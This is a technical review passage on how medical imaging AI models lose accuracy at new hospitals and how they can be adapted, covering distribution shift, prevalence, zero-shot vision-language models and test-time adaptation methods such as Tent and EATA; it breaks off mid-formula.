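# Adapting medical AI models to new hospitals with few or no labelled cases

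## What changes when a model moves to a new hospital

Medical imaging models are programs, now mostly neural networks, that take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin or retina and return a diagnosis, a risk score or the outline of an organ or tumour. Developers train them on images from one or more hospitals, labelled with the correct answers. Other hospitals then use them, often with worse results than the developers had. The hospitals whose data trained a model are its source sites, and a new hospital that uses it is a target site. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target data, whether in the images, the patients or how findings relate to diagnoses. A hospital facing such a shift can use the model as it is or adapt it to local data, and researchers disagree about which is wiser and how much local data adaptation requires. The choice is difficult partly because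 several different things can change between two hospitals, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### From pixels to a decision

Most of these networks have a large encoder and a small head. The encoder passes the image through many layers of arithmetic to produce a list of numbers, called features, and the head turns the features into an answer. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained a chest X-ray network whose encoder reduces each image to 1,024 features. Its head has a separate set of weights for each answer. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in both the encoder and the head until the network's scores for labelled images are close to the labels.

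A classification model labels the whole image, for example as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A segmentation model labels each pixel, for example as tumour or not, to produce an outline. Outlines are usually evaluated with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their two areas. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 80, their Dice score is 0.8.

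The usual measure of a classifier's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. But to act on the scores, a clinic must choose a decision threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm. The threshold determines the sensitivity (the share of sick patients who trigger an alarm) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients who do not).

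A model can rank patients as well at a new hospital as it did before and still make the wrong decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography model at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images the team had tested before. But with a threshold chosen from 2016 data, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUROC did not reveal this problem, and the team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

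### Scanners, patients and labels

Write X for the image and Y for its label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) starts from the factorisation

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$$

in which P(X) describes which images turn up at a hospital and P(Y|X) which label goes with a given image. If P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) stays the same, the difference is a covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, cut the possibilities finer, by what has changed in the clinic.

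Different equipment is a familiar reason for a model to perform worse at a new hospital. For example, researchers might develop a brain tumour model on a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and a hospital might then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Differences in protocol, resolution or contrast can also reduce performance. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of equipment in a Swiss screening programme, where one commercial product scored 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine on a scale up to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. With a single threshold of 23, the software caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens machines, 90.5% on the GE machines and 65.7%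 on the Philips machines. Only 35 of the cancers came from Philips machines, so the true figure there could be anywhere from 48% to 81%, but the finding that scores were lower is based on thousands of images. An executive at the software's manufacturer said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Lowering the threshold for Philips machines recovered only part of the loss in detection.

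Patients also differ between hospitals. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) pairs skin images from US clinics with images from Australia and New Zealand, where patient demographics and disease frequency differed. In the brain tumour example, Castro and colleagues add that a research cohort of mostly older patients differs from the hospital's future patients in brain size, brain appearance and mix of tumours.

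Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, needs separate treatment, because it changes what an alarm means even if the model works exactly as before. Take a model with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.80, and 1,000 patients at a hospital where 20% have the disease. The model flags 170 of the 200 sick patients and, wrongly, 160 of the 800 healthy ones. So 170 of its 330 alarms are correct, about 52%. Now move it to a hospital where prevalence is 2%. It flags 17 of the 20 sick patients and 196 of the 980 healthy ones, and 17 correct alarms out of 213 is 8%. In general, with prevalence p,

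$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The model's weights and AUROC have not changed. Its negative results are more reliable at the second hospital, because the share of unflagged patients who are sick falls from about 4.5% to 0.4%. This calculation assumes that sick patients are similar at both hospitals. If those at the second hospital arrive at an earlier stage of the disease, sensitivity may drop too.

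Labelling practices can also differ between hospitals. Castro and colleagues note that hospitals may follow different grading scales, or that senior radiologists may do the labelling in one place and trainees in another. The same image then gets a different label, which means P(Y|X) has changed. A segmentation model learns to outline tumours the way the people who labelled its training data did, so a low Dice score at a new hospital may mean only that the radiologists there draw larger outlines. Software that extracts labels from written reports also introduces errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that finds nothing to suggest pneumonia, but which an automatic labeller marked as pneumonia.

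Cohen and colleagues argue that chest X-ray models perform poorly on new datasets because of the labels rather than the images. They reason that image differences should impair performance on every finding, yet models recognised an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs quite well across datasets and did poorly on pneumonia and "infiltration". They also gave the network's head a separate set of weights for each finding in each dataset, and penalised it whenever two sets for the same finding differed. The sets still differed for several findings, including masses, nodules and fibrosis. Neither result is conclusive, because a large heart shadow may survive a change of scanner better than a faint haze does, and separate weights could be compensating for scanner differences that the encoder lets through. The relabelling evidence they cite is stronger because it compares labels for identical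 images. When other groups relabelled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, agreement with the original pneumonia labels was as low as 10% on the F1 scale, which penalises both misses and false alarms and where 100% is perfect.

### What a hospital can learn from images alone

Hospitals with scanners accumulate images routinely, but labelling them takes a specialist's time, so it matters how much a hospital can find out without labels. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) use two tests to compare a few hundred new images with a reference set that represents the data on which the developers validated the model. The first test compares the model's output scores and is good at detecting a change in prevalence, since more disease means more high scores. The second compares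 features from a separate encoder trained without labels and is better at detecting a change in the images. With 250 mammography exams, tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80% of scanner shifts, while the output test detected only 25%.

The method tells the causes apart by estimating the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resampling the reference set to match it and comparing features again. If the difference disappears, prevalence was the cause. If it persists, the images have changed, and a further check of the outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too. With 500 images, the method correctly identified a pure prevalence shift 85% of the time on average, and a pure scanner shift 89% of the time. It needed 1,000 images to reach 85% when both shifts occurred together. The researchers created these shifts by resampling public datasets in known proportions,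 and the mixture at a real hospital is probably messier.

Even in these tests the method could not distinguish a new scanner from a new population, since both alter the images. It also cannot detect a labelling shift, nor can any other method that looks only at images. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and identical patients, but one labels a faint haze as pneumonia and the other does not. Their images are the same, so any feature, score or statistic computed from those images is also the same. Much of the research on adaptation excludes this case by definition. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024), for instance, defines distribution shift as a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) held fixed. Castro and colleagues expect that a hospital may have to relabel part of the data to correct for a labelling shift. They also point out that images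 arriving after deployment have no reference labels, so measuring the model's performance is difficult or impossible until somebody labels a few.

### Two measured failures

In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on hospital records from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to predict which severely ill patients would survive continuous dialysis, a slower and gentler form of dialysis for people who cannot tolerate the ordinary kind. The model's AUROC fell from 0.835 on UCLA patients held back from training to 0.633 on patients at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital.

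Prevalence cannot explain the fall, because the share of good outcomes was nearly equal in the two test groups (52.2% and 51.6%). The researchers suspect differences in data collection, mainly that UCLA's records included more laboratory tests. Their set-up may have made this worse, because they kept only the variables that both hospitals recorded, which cut UCLA's 2,302 to 626. Where a numerical variable was missing at Cedars-Sinai, they filled in the UCLA average, so the model may have received the same number for every patient there for some inputs.

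The researchers also trained a model at Cedars-Sinai and tested it at UCLA. It did well at Cedars-Sinai and lost accuracy at UCLA, though the article's main text does not give a figure for the loss. The "opposite behavior" they report refers to which hospital had the better result, not to a gain in accuracy after the move. This reversal means the patients at Cedars-Sinai were not simply harder to predict. A model trained on data from both hospitals, including UCLA patients who never had the treatment, reached 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai and 0.770 at UCLA.

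*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and well-documented failure in imaging. A network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospital network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time on both sources.

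Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling the training data. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of them, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. The original model's internal score of 0.931 therefore partly reflected its ability to tell the two hospitals apart. Tested on each hospital separately, the same model scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana, where the estimate is imprecise (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 images showed pneumonia. Networks have changed since 2018, but Rafferty and Rajan again found substantial losses when they trained seven architectures on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. A classifier could still identify which collection an image came from with near-perfect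 accuracy.

### What the hospital has to supply

Researchers often describe the use of a model at a new hospital as "zero-shot", which can mean either that the model gets no labels from the new site or that it was never trained for the task at all. A pneumonia classifier trained on labelled X-rays from three hospitals and used unchanged at a fourth is zero-shot only in the first sense. A general model that learned from pairs of images and reports is zero-shot in both senses when a user asks it about a condition for which it never had labels. Here, "zero-shot" means use without any labelled cases from the target hospital, however the model learned its task, because the need for local labels determines how much work falls on the hospital's staff.

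Su and colleagues sort methods by what hospitals are able to share. Some methods require the source data, or several hospitals training together, so a hospital that has only the finished model cannot use them. That hospital has four options. It can use a broadly trained model unchanged, which requires only the images it wants read. It can adjust the model on unlabelled local images, which reflect scanners and patients but not labelling habits. It can have a clinician label a handful of cases, typically between one and a few dozen, and adapt the model on those, which is called few-shot adaptation. Or it can collect a larger labelled dataset of its own and fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train some or all of its weights.

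## The case for using one broadly trained model unchanged

A hospital can use a finished model without changing any of its weights. People who favour this approach think that most failures at new hospitals come from narrow training. The pneumonia network that lost accuracy in Indiana was trained on data from two sources, and the dialysis model that failed at Cedars-Sinai was trained on data from one. Proponents argue that if a model is trained on enough scanners, patients and diseases, little at the next hospital will be new to it. Every hospital can then run the same version, so evidence from one site, including any faults found there, is relevant to the others. Hospitals also do not have to train on local images or judge whether their own adjustments have helped.

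Another argument for a single broad model is the time and labour needed to build a separate one for each disease. A Chinese news article, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), quotes the DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, as saying that a model for a single disease usually takes two years to train, relies heavily on manual labelling and cannot be used for other diseases. Carey's *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework* reports that Siddhant Dogra of NYU Langone Health and colleagues want to replace the current mixture of narrow tools with one generalist model. They argue that the limits of narrow tools mean radiologists still have to review and edit every examination.

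### Learning from scans and reports

Broad training became practical once developers could train models without labels. Hospitals keep a radiologist's written report with almost every scan, and image–text training uses the report in place of a label. An image encoder turns each scan into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each report into a list of the same length. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. For each batch of scans and their reports, it computes the similarity of every scan to every report, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs relative to the mismatched ones.

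The best-known method of this kind is CLIP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning*, write its contrastive loss, the quantity that training minimises, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(V_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(V_i,T_j)/\tau)}$$

where V is the list for a scan, T is the list for a report, and the temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and the first scan has a similarity of 0.31 to its own report and 0.20 and 0.10 to the other two. With τ = 0.07 the three exponentials are 83.8, 17.4 and 4.2. The fraction is then 83.8/105.4, or 0.795, and this scan contributes −log 0.795, about 0.23, to the sum. A scan that matched its own report far better than the others would contribute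 almost nothing. In practice a second term swaps the roles of scan and report, and training minimises the average of the two.

Nothing in this procedure singles out a disease, so the result is not yet a classifier. A user makes it one by writing prompts. Suppose a new X-ray has a similarity of 0.31 to "pneumonia" and 0.27 to "no pneumonia". At the same temperature,

$$P(\text{pneumonia}) = \frac{e^{0.31/0.07}}{e^{0.31/0.07}+e^{0.27/0.07}} = \frac{83.8}{83.8+47.3} \approx 0.64$$

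CheXzero, a chest X-ray model from 2022, classifies images this way, so a user can look for a different finding just by changing the text prompt.

The 0.64 depends on the temperature, so it does not mean a 64% chance of pneumonia. At a temperature of 0.01, the same two similarities would give 0.98. Changing the temperature does not change how patients rank, so AUROC stays the same. But a hospital that leaves the weights unchanged may still have to set its own alarm threshold, as the London screening sites did.

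Radiology reports are also harder to learn from than ordinary captions. A photograph's caption may mention only a dog, whereas a report has many sentences, and the same sentences recur from patient to patient. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SentZero* that when two patients' reports both state that the lungs are clear, the contrastive loss pushes the first patient's scan away from the statement in the second patient's report, even though it is true of both. For their model, SentZero, they used a language model to split each report into single findings and to add a shorter version of each, so that "There is mild opacity in the bilateral lung base" also yields "There is opacity". Where two patients share a statement, an extra term in the loss pulls the best-matching fifth of the image regions towards it. The gain from such refinements is modest. On X-rays from Indiana, the full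 model had an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.875 for a version without these and two other additions.

### Outlines from a text prompt

A segmentation model needs to link the text prompt to particular points in the scan. *VoxTell* (Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on more than 62,000 CT, MRI and PET volumes from 158 public datasets, with outlines of 1,087 kinds of structure and lesion. The image network compresses the volume into coarse features and then rebuilds the detail in stages, until it can mark each point as inside or outside the outline. VoxTell combines text and image at every stage, whereas earlier models did so only at the end. This should help with prompts that depend on position, such as "lesion in right lung". Some training prompts name things that are absent from the scan, for which the correct outline is empty.

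While assembling the data, the team found that datasets used the same word differently. For example, "liver" included tumours in some datasets and excluded them in others. The team rewrote the labels to remove such conflicts. This suggests that a hospital could partly correct for differences in labelling habits by stating its own convention in the prompt, provided that the training data included words for that convention.

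VoxTell depends on those 158 sets of outlines. In *GLINT*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reports alone rather than outlines. It marks the image regions that best match a sentence. On collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in the public SIIM collection, its Dice score was 0.317, the best among the zero-shot models they compared. Networks they trained on SIIM's own outlines scored roughly 0.48 to 0.58.

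### Results at hospitals outside the training data

Chest X-rays provide the most comparable evidence because many groups test on the same public collections. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CheXLoc, a model whose training gives clinical words such as "effusion" more weight than filler words. CheXLoc and SentZero both learned from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital, without any labels from the collections below.

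| Model | Test collection | Task | Zero-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentZero | Open-I (Indiana) | 18 findings | 0.889 |
| SentZero | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 14 findings | 0.839 |
| SentZero | PadChest (Spain) | 192 findings | 0.861 |
| SentZero | CheXpert (Stanford) | 5 findings | 0.904 |
| CheXLoc | Shenzhen | tuberculosis | 0.974 |
| CheXLoc | TBX11K | tuberculosis | 0.913 |
| CheXLoc | SIIM | pneumothorax | 0.600 |
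| CheXLoc | COVIDx | COVID-19 | 0.528 |

SentZero beat all eight earlier models in the comparison on the first three collections. On CheXpert, which has only 500 test cases, a 2024 model called CARZero scored higher, at 0.923. CheXLoc's results vary much more. Its tuberculosis scores are excellent, although the Shenzhen test set has just 134 images. For COVID-19, the 95% interval runs from 0.475 to 0.588, so the model may have done no better than chance. Liu and colleagues also had CheXLoc write reports for 2,955 Indiana X-rays without local tuning. It ranked second of ten models, behind MedGemma-4B, which is about fourteen times as large.

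Both models start from RAD-DINO, an image encoder that other researchers had trained without text on 838,336 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and other collections, so their results don't establish that one hospital's reports provide enough variety. Some test images may have been among those X-rays. The encoder would not have learned the test labels, since this stage used none, but it might already suit the target hospital's scanners.

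Two models published in leading journals in 2026 test the argument on larger scans and archives. *RADAR*, published in *Science* in September, describes a model trained on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced abdominal CT examinations. Its developers divided the abdomen into 18 anatomical structures and paired each one with the part of the report that describes it, which gave 15 million image–text pairs. The model diagnoses by comparing the scan's similarity to a positive and a negative prompt, as in the pneumonia example. Another news article, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), gives an average AUROC of 0.913 for 146 findings in 39,160 internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. The drop is small, but each outside centre covered only 68 to 136 of the findings, so the two averages cover different sets of findings. On 27,267 emergency CT examinations, the model's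 average AUROC was 0.904 for 17 acute conditions.

RADAR also did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists who read scans from 300 patients, and slightly worse than the other three, all senior. As 澎湃新闻 notes, radiologists in practice also use the patient's history and laboratory results. The developers have published the weights, so a hospital can use its own computers to run the exact version they tested. They still value single-disease models for their precision and do not present RADAR as a replacement for them.

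*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes NeuroVFM, a model trained on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes of the head and neck from Michigan Medicine. Its encoder learns without radiology reports, by predicting the features of a hidden part of each volume from the visible part. Each diagnosis then needs a classification head trained on labelled cases. For Alzheimer's disease, the researchers trained this head on one research cohort and applied it unchanged to two others, without using any labels from those two. AUROC was 0.935 in the AIBL cohort (95% interval 0.900 to 0.964) and 0.881 in OASIS-1 (0.805 to 0.942). A model trained on the same Michigan scans together with their reports scored 0.762 and 0.691. Reports may be a poor training signal for this task, since radiologists do not usually write an Alzheimer's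 diagnosis into them.

Research cohorts also tend to have cleaner diagnoses than a hospital's ordinary patients. Sidharthan (2026) notes in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* that NeuroVFM still needs broader validation across health systems. Image–text training is still used for brain scans. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a model trained on Michigan Medicine scans with a contrastive image–text loss.

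Reports on other CT models also support using one model unchanged, but in less detail. Yee's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* quotes the developers of Stanford's Merlin on its "consistent and strong performance" across more than 44,000 outside scans. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) adds that Merlin beat tools built for the individual tasks. The most practical result comes from *weight for Astra*, the download page for a model that drafts CT reports. At outside clinical sites, without site-specific fine-tuning, Astra sped up chest report drafting by 29.6% and made abdominal reports by junior and mid-level radiologists 11.3% more complete.

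### CheXzero and CXR-CLIP near chance

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, August 2026) seems to contradict all this. It reports results for CheXzero and a similar model, CXR-CLIP, on CheXpert images without retraining. Their mean AUROCs over five findings were 0.56 and 0.58 respectively, barely better than chance. CheXzero's developers had reported about 0.89 for five CheXpert findings in 2022. CXR-CLIP's original paper gives no directly comparable figure, because it measured how accurately the model sorted CheXpert images into five groups. The lowest CheXpert score among the eight earlier zero-shot models that Yoon and colleagues list is 0.750.

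The tests differ in how the images were prepared and labelled. Bouaziz and colleagues put all images through one pipeline, which resizes them to 224 by 224 pixels without keeping their proportions and standardises their brightness. A model usually does best on images prepared as they were in its training. Bouaziz and colleagues also used labels that software had extracted from reports, and counted every "uncertain" label as negative. CheXzero's developers used CheXpert's own test set, which radiologists had labelled.

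These differences hardly seem enough to explain the drop from 0.89 to 0.56. A table in the same supplement suggests an error in the evaluation. Across CheXpert's 14 findings, 13 ordinary networks all have mean AUROCs near chance, between 0.48 and 0.52. One of them, ResNet-18, scores 0.518 for consolidation in that table but 0.926 in a separate check of the same finding. If CheXzero and CXR-CLIP were affected by the same error, their scores are weak evidence about either model. Bouaziz and colleagues present the two figures only as context and base no conclusion on them.

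They also warn that some public versions of CXR-CLIP had CheXpert in their training data, so even the 0.58 may not be a result on unfamiliar images. Such contamination normally inflates a model's score, which makes the low result even stranger. Broad training increases this risk because each public dataset used to train a model leaves one fewer for testing it. Rokuss and colleagues tested VoxTell only on datasets that they had kept out of training. They note that developers of rival models commonly test on images held back from each training dataset, which measures performance on new patients at hospitals already represented in the training data.

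The controlled part of the August study supports using a model unchanged. Bouaziz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers using only NIH labels and tested them on CheXpert for seven findings shared by both datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, depending on the starting weights and how much of the network they trained. They did not record the variation between runs, so differences within that range may not be meaningful.

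Their main concern is that a model's features may carry traces of an image's origin, which they call source-proxy leakage. To test for it, they froze the encoders and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the features alone, which folder of the Open-I collection an image came from. The classifier succeeded often enough for them to report leakage. The folder is only a "proxy" because Open-I does not record hospitals, and folders may not correspond to them. A head trained on such features could use the origin as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia network could score patients partly by recognising Mount Sinai. The leakage test cannot show whether a head does so.

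Developers can try to remove these traces during training. Domain generalization methods use data from several source hospitals to prepare a model for one that supplied no data. Some randomly vary the contrast, noise and resolution of the training images so that the network cannot rely on the look of one scanner. Others penalise the encoder when features from different sources have different statistics, or when a second network can predict the source from those features.

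Of the three methods Bouaziz and colleagues tried for removing these traces, the one that erased most of the folder information, a layer that evens out contrast within each image, also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. Some loss is expected because when a disease is more common at one source, features that hide the source will tend to hide some information about the disease too.

### Rare findings

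A common objection to zero-shot use is that a model best recognises what appeared often in its pretraining data. COVID-19 is the clearest case. MIMIC-CXR was released in 2019, so none of its reports mentions the disease, and CheXLoc could not reliably identify patients who had it. Kondepudi and colleagues measured a related effect with labelled data. The performance of NeuroVFM and competing models rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positive training cases, over at least four orders of magnitude. If image–text training follows the same rule, going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A finding ten times rarer would then need a collection ten times larger for the same accuracy, and hospitals with unusual patients would be affected most.

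Those who favour scale reply that the collections are still growing and that models still improve with more data. NeuroVFM's AUROC rose by 7 to 10 points, on a scale of 100, when its pretraining data grew from 5% of the Michigan archive to all of it, with no sign of levelling off. But the added patients all came from one health system, so the experiment is better evidence for more data than for more varied data.

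Supporters can also point out that language lets a model describe a rare finding in common words. GLINT averaged 0.863 over all 192 findings in PadChest and 0.917 over a subset of 20 rare ones. KAD, an earlier model, scored slightly lower on the rare subset (0.735) than on the full set (0.750), so GLINT's higher score on rare findings is not simply due to the test. Still, a finding that is rare in a Spanish collection may be common in Boston reports, and some rare findings are easy to see.

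Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Radiologists mention pneumothorax constantly, though often to rule it out, yet CheXLoc's AUROC for it was only 0.600. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 1% of the labelled SIIM training images, about 93 X-rays, its F1 score was 86.8%. F1 and AUROC are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the encoder had captured much of the information it needed and that the text prompt did not make good use of it.

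## The case for adapting on unlabelled local images

The 93 X-rays that made CheXLoc useful for pneumothorax were labelled. Supporters of unsupervised adaptation would rather use the many unlabelled scans that hospitals already have. Kumari and Singh (2023), in *Deep learning for unsupervised domain adaptation in medical imaging*, point out that labelled datasets are scarce and, because of privacy concerns, hard to share.

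Earlier methods trained a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. Source-free adaptation needs only the model and the local images, so a hospital can run it on its own computers. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fang, Yap and colleagues, 2023) lists the obstacles to using the source data: patient privacy, the cost of storing and sending large datasets, and the computing power needed to process them again. Source-free adaptation that happens while the model is in use is also called test-time adaptation.

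Supporters expect this to work because a scanner affects all its images in much the same way. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual tests underestimate models because they don't let a model use earlier images from the same source. After a few dozen scans from a new machine, a program can measure how they differ from the training images and correct for the difference. The argument covers only changes in the images, not changes in how they are labelled, and Kumari and Singh note that most adaptation methods have the same limit.

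### Resetting the normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a standard range. Such a layer takes one feature at a time, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, the network computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses the stored averages, which describe the source hospitals' images.

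Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the source, so a value of 12 is normalized to (12 − 10)/2 = 1. A brighter scanner at the target adds 4 to every value. The same tissue now gives 16, which is normalized to 3 using the stored statistics, so the later layers receive a number three times as large as they should. If the hospital recomputes the mean from its own images, it gets 14, and (16 − 14)/2 is 1 again.

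With few local images the new mean is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the old one:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{target}}$$

They treat the variance the same way. Here n is the number of local images, and N is the number of images the source statistics count for. In the example, N = 16 and n = 8 give a mean of 11.3, a third of the way from the old value to the new one. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a public collection of blurred and otherwise damaged photographs. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images at a time and to 50.7% with all of them. Without any source statistics (N = 0), the adapted network needed about eight images to beat the unadapted one, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

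*Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) applies the idea to brain tumours on MRI. Its method gradually moves the stored mean and variance towards the target's. It keeps the scale and shift consistent with the source's, on the assumption that these two carry over between hospitals.

One result in Schneider and colleagues' paper supports leaving a broadly trained model alone. For a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, resetting the statistics changed the error score only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version the score got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. If training has already covered enough kinds of image, there may be nothing left for the reset to correct, but nobody has shown that medical collections are that broad.

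### Tent and confident mistakes

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and adjust the scale and shift too. Without labels they cannot measure error, so they use the entropy of the model's predictions instead:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to answer c. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions are more often correct and that heavier image damage raises entropy, so they reasoned that lowering entropy should lower error.

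For each batch, Tent replaces the stored means and standard deviations with those of the batch and makes its predictions. It then calculates how a small change in each γ and β would affect the entropy, and adjusts them slightly to reduce it. The next batch passes through the adjusted network. All other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed. On damaged photographs, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing the statistics alone.

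Lowering entropy can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives one pixel a probability of 0.70 for "healthy" and 0.30 for "tumour". With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.61. If Tent raises the probability of "healthy" to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.20, whether or not the pixel is healthy. But if the pixel is part of a tumour, the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 0.30 to 0.05, and the ordinary training loss, −log of that probability, has risen from 1.20 to 3.00. The hospital cannot compute this loss without a label, so it can see only that the model has become more confident.

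Minimising the entropy of one pixel alone always pushes its prediction further towards the answer it already favours. Tent can correct a mistake only because all pixels share the same γ and β. If most pixels are right, a change that makes them more confident may also correct some of the wrong ones. This suggests that Tent needs a model that is already mostly right. When Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

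### One patient, a batch or a stream

How badly this goes depends on how many images the program adapts to at once. The most cautious approach is to adapt to a single patient and then restore the original model, so that a bad adjustment cannot affect the next patient. Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, also consider it the most realistic, because hospitals need results for each patient on demand and may run several scanners side by side. But statistics computed from one scan are noisy. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent on noisy photographs one at a time, and accuracy fell from 2.2% to 0.1%. When they computed the statistics over a sliding window of the last 32 images, accuracy rose to 28.1%.

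A batch gives steadier statistics, but they also depend on which patients are in it. Suppose a feature is 4 in patients with a disease and 0 in everyone else. At a source where 20% of patients have the disease, the mean is 0.8, so a patient with the disease is 3.2 above it. In a batch from a specialist clinic where 80% have the disease, the mean is 3.2, so the same patient is only 0.8 above it. Resetting the statistics to this batch therefore removes part of the disease signal along with the scanner's effect.

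Screening has the opposite problem. If one woman in 150 has breast cancer, about two thirds of batches of 64 contain no cancer at all. A model that confidently classified every woman as healthy would have very low entropy and find no cancers. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that earlier methods may depend on: a single type of shift, a batch of samples at each step, and an even mix of classes throughout. A screening service never meets the third condition.

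When images arrive in a continuing stream, the program keeps its adjustments from one batch to the next, so it can learn from thousands of images, but its mistakes also accumulate. Niu and colleagues ran Tent through a series of differently damaged photographs without resetting it. After the first three types of damage, its accuracy fell rapidly, eventually to 0%, even on undamaged photographs. When they mixed 15 types of severe damage, much as a hospital mixes images from different scanners, Tent's accuracy was 2.3%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation.

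Their own method, EATA, makes three changes to Tent. It ignores images with high entropy, and weights the others by

$$S = e^{E_0-E}\ \text{ if } E<E_0,\qquad S=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

where E is the image's entropy and the threshold E₀ is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of those it has already used, which saves computing time. On one set of noisy photographs the two filters together cut the error from 71.6% to 65.0%, and the program learned from only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

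EATA's remaining change is a penalty that keeps each γ and β near its original value,

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{original}})^2$$

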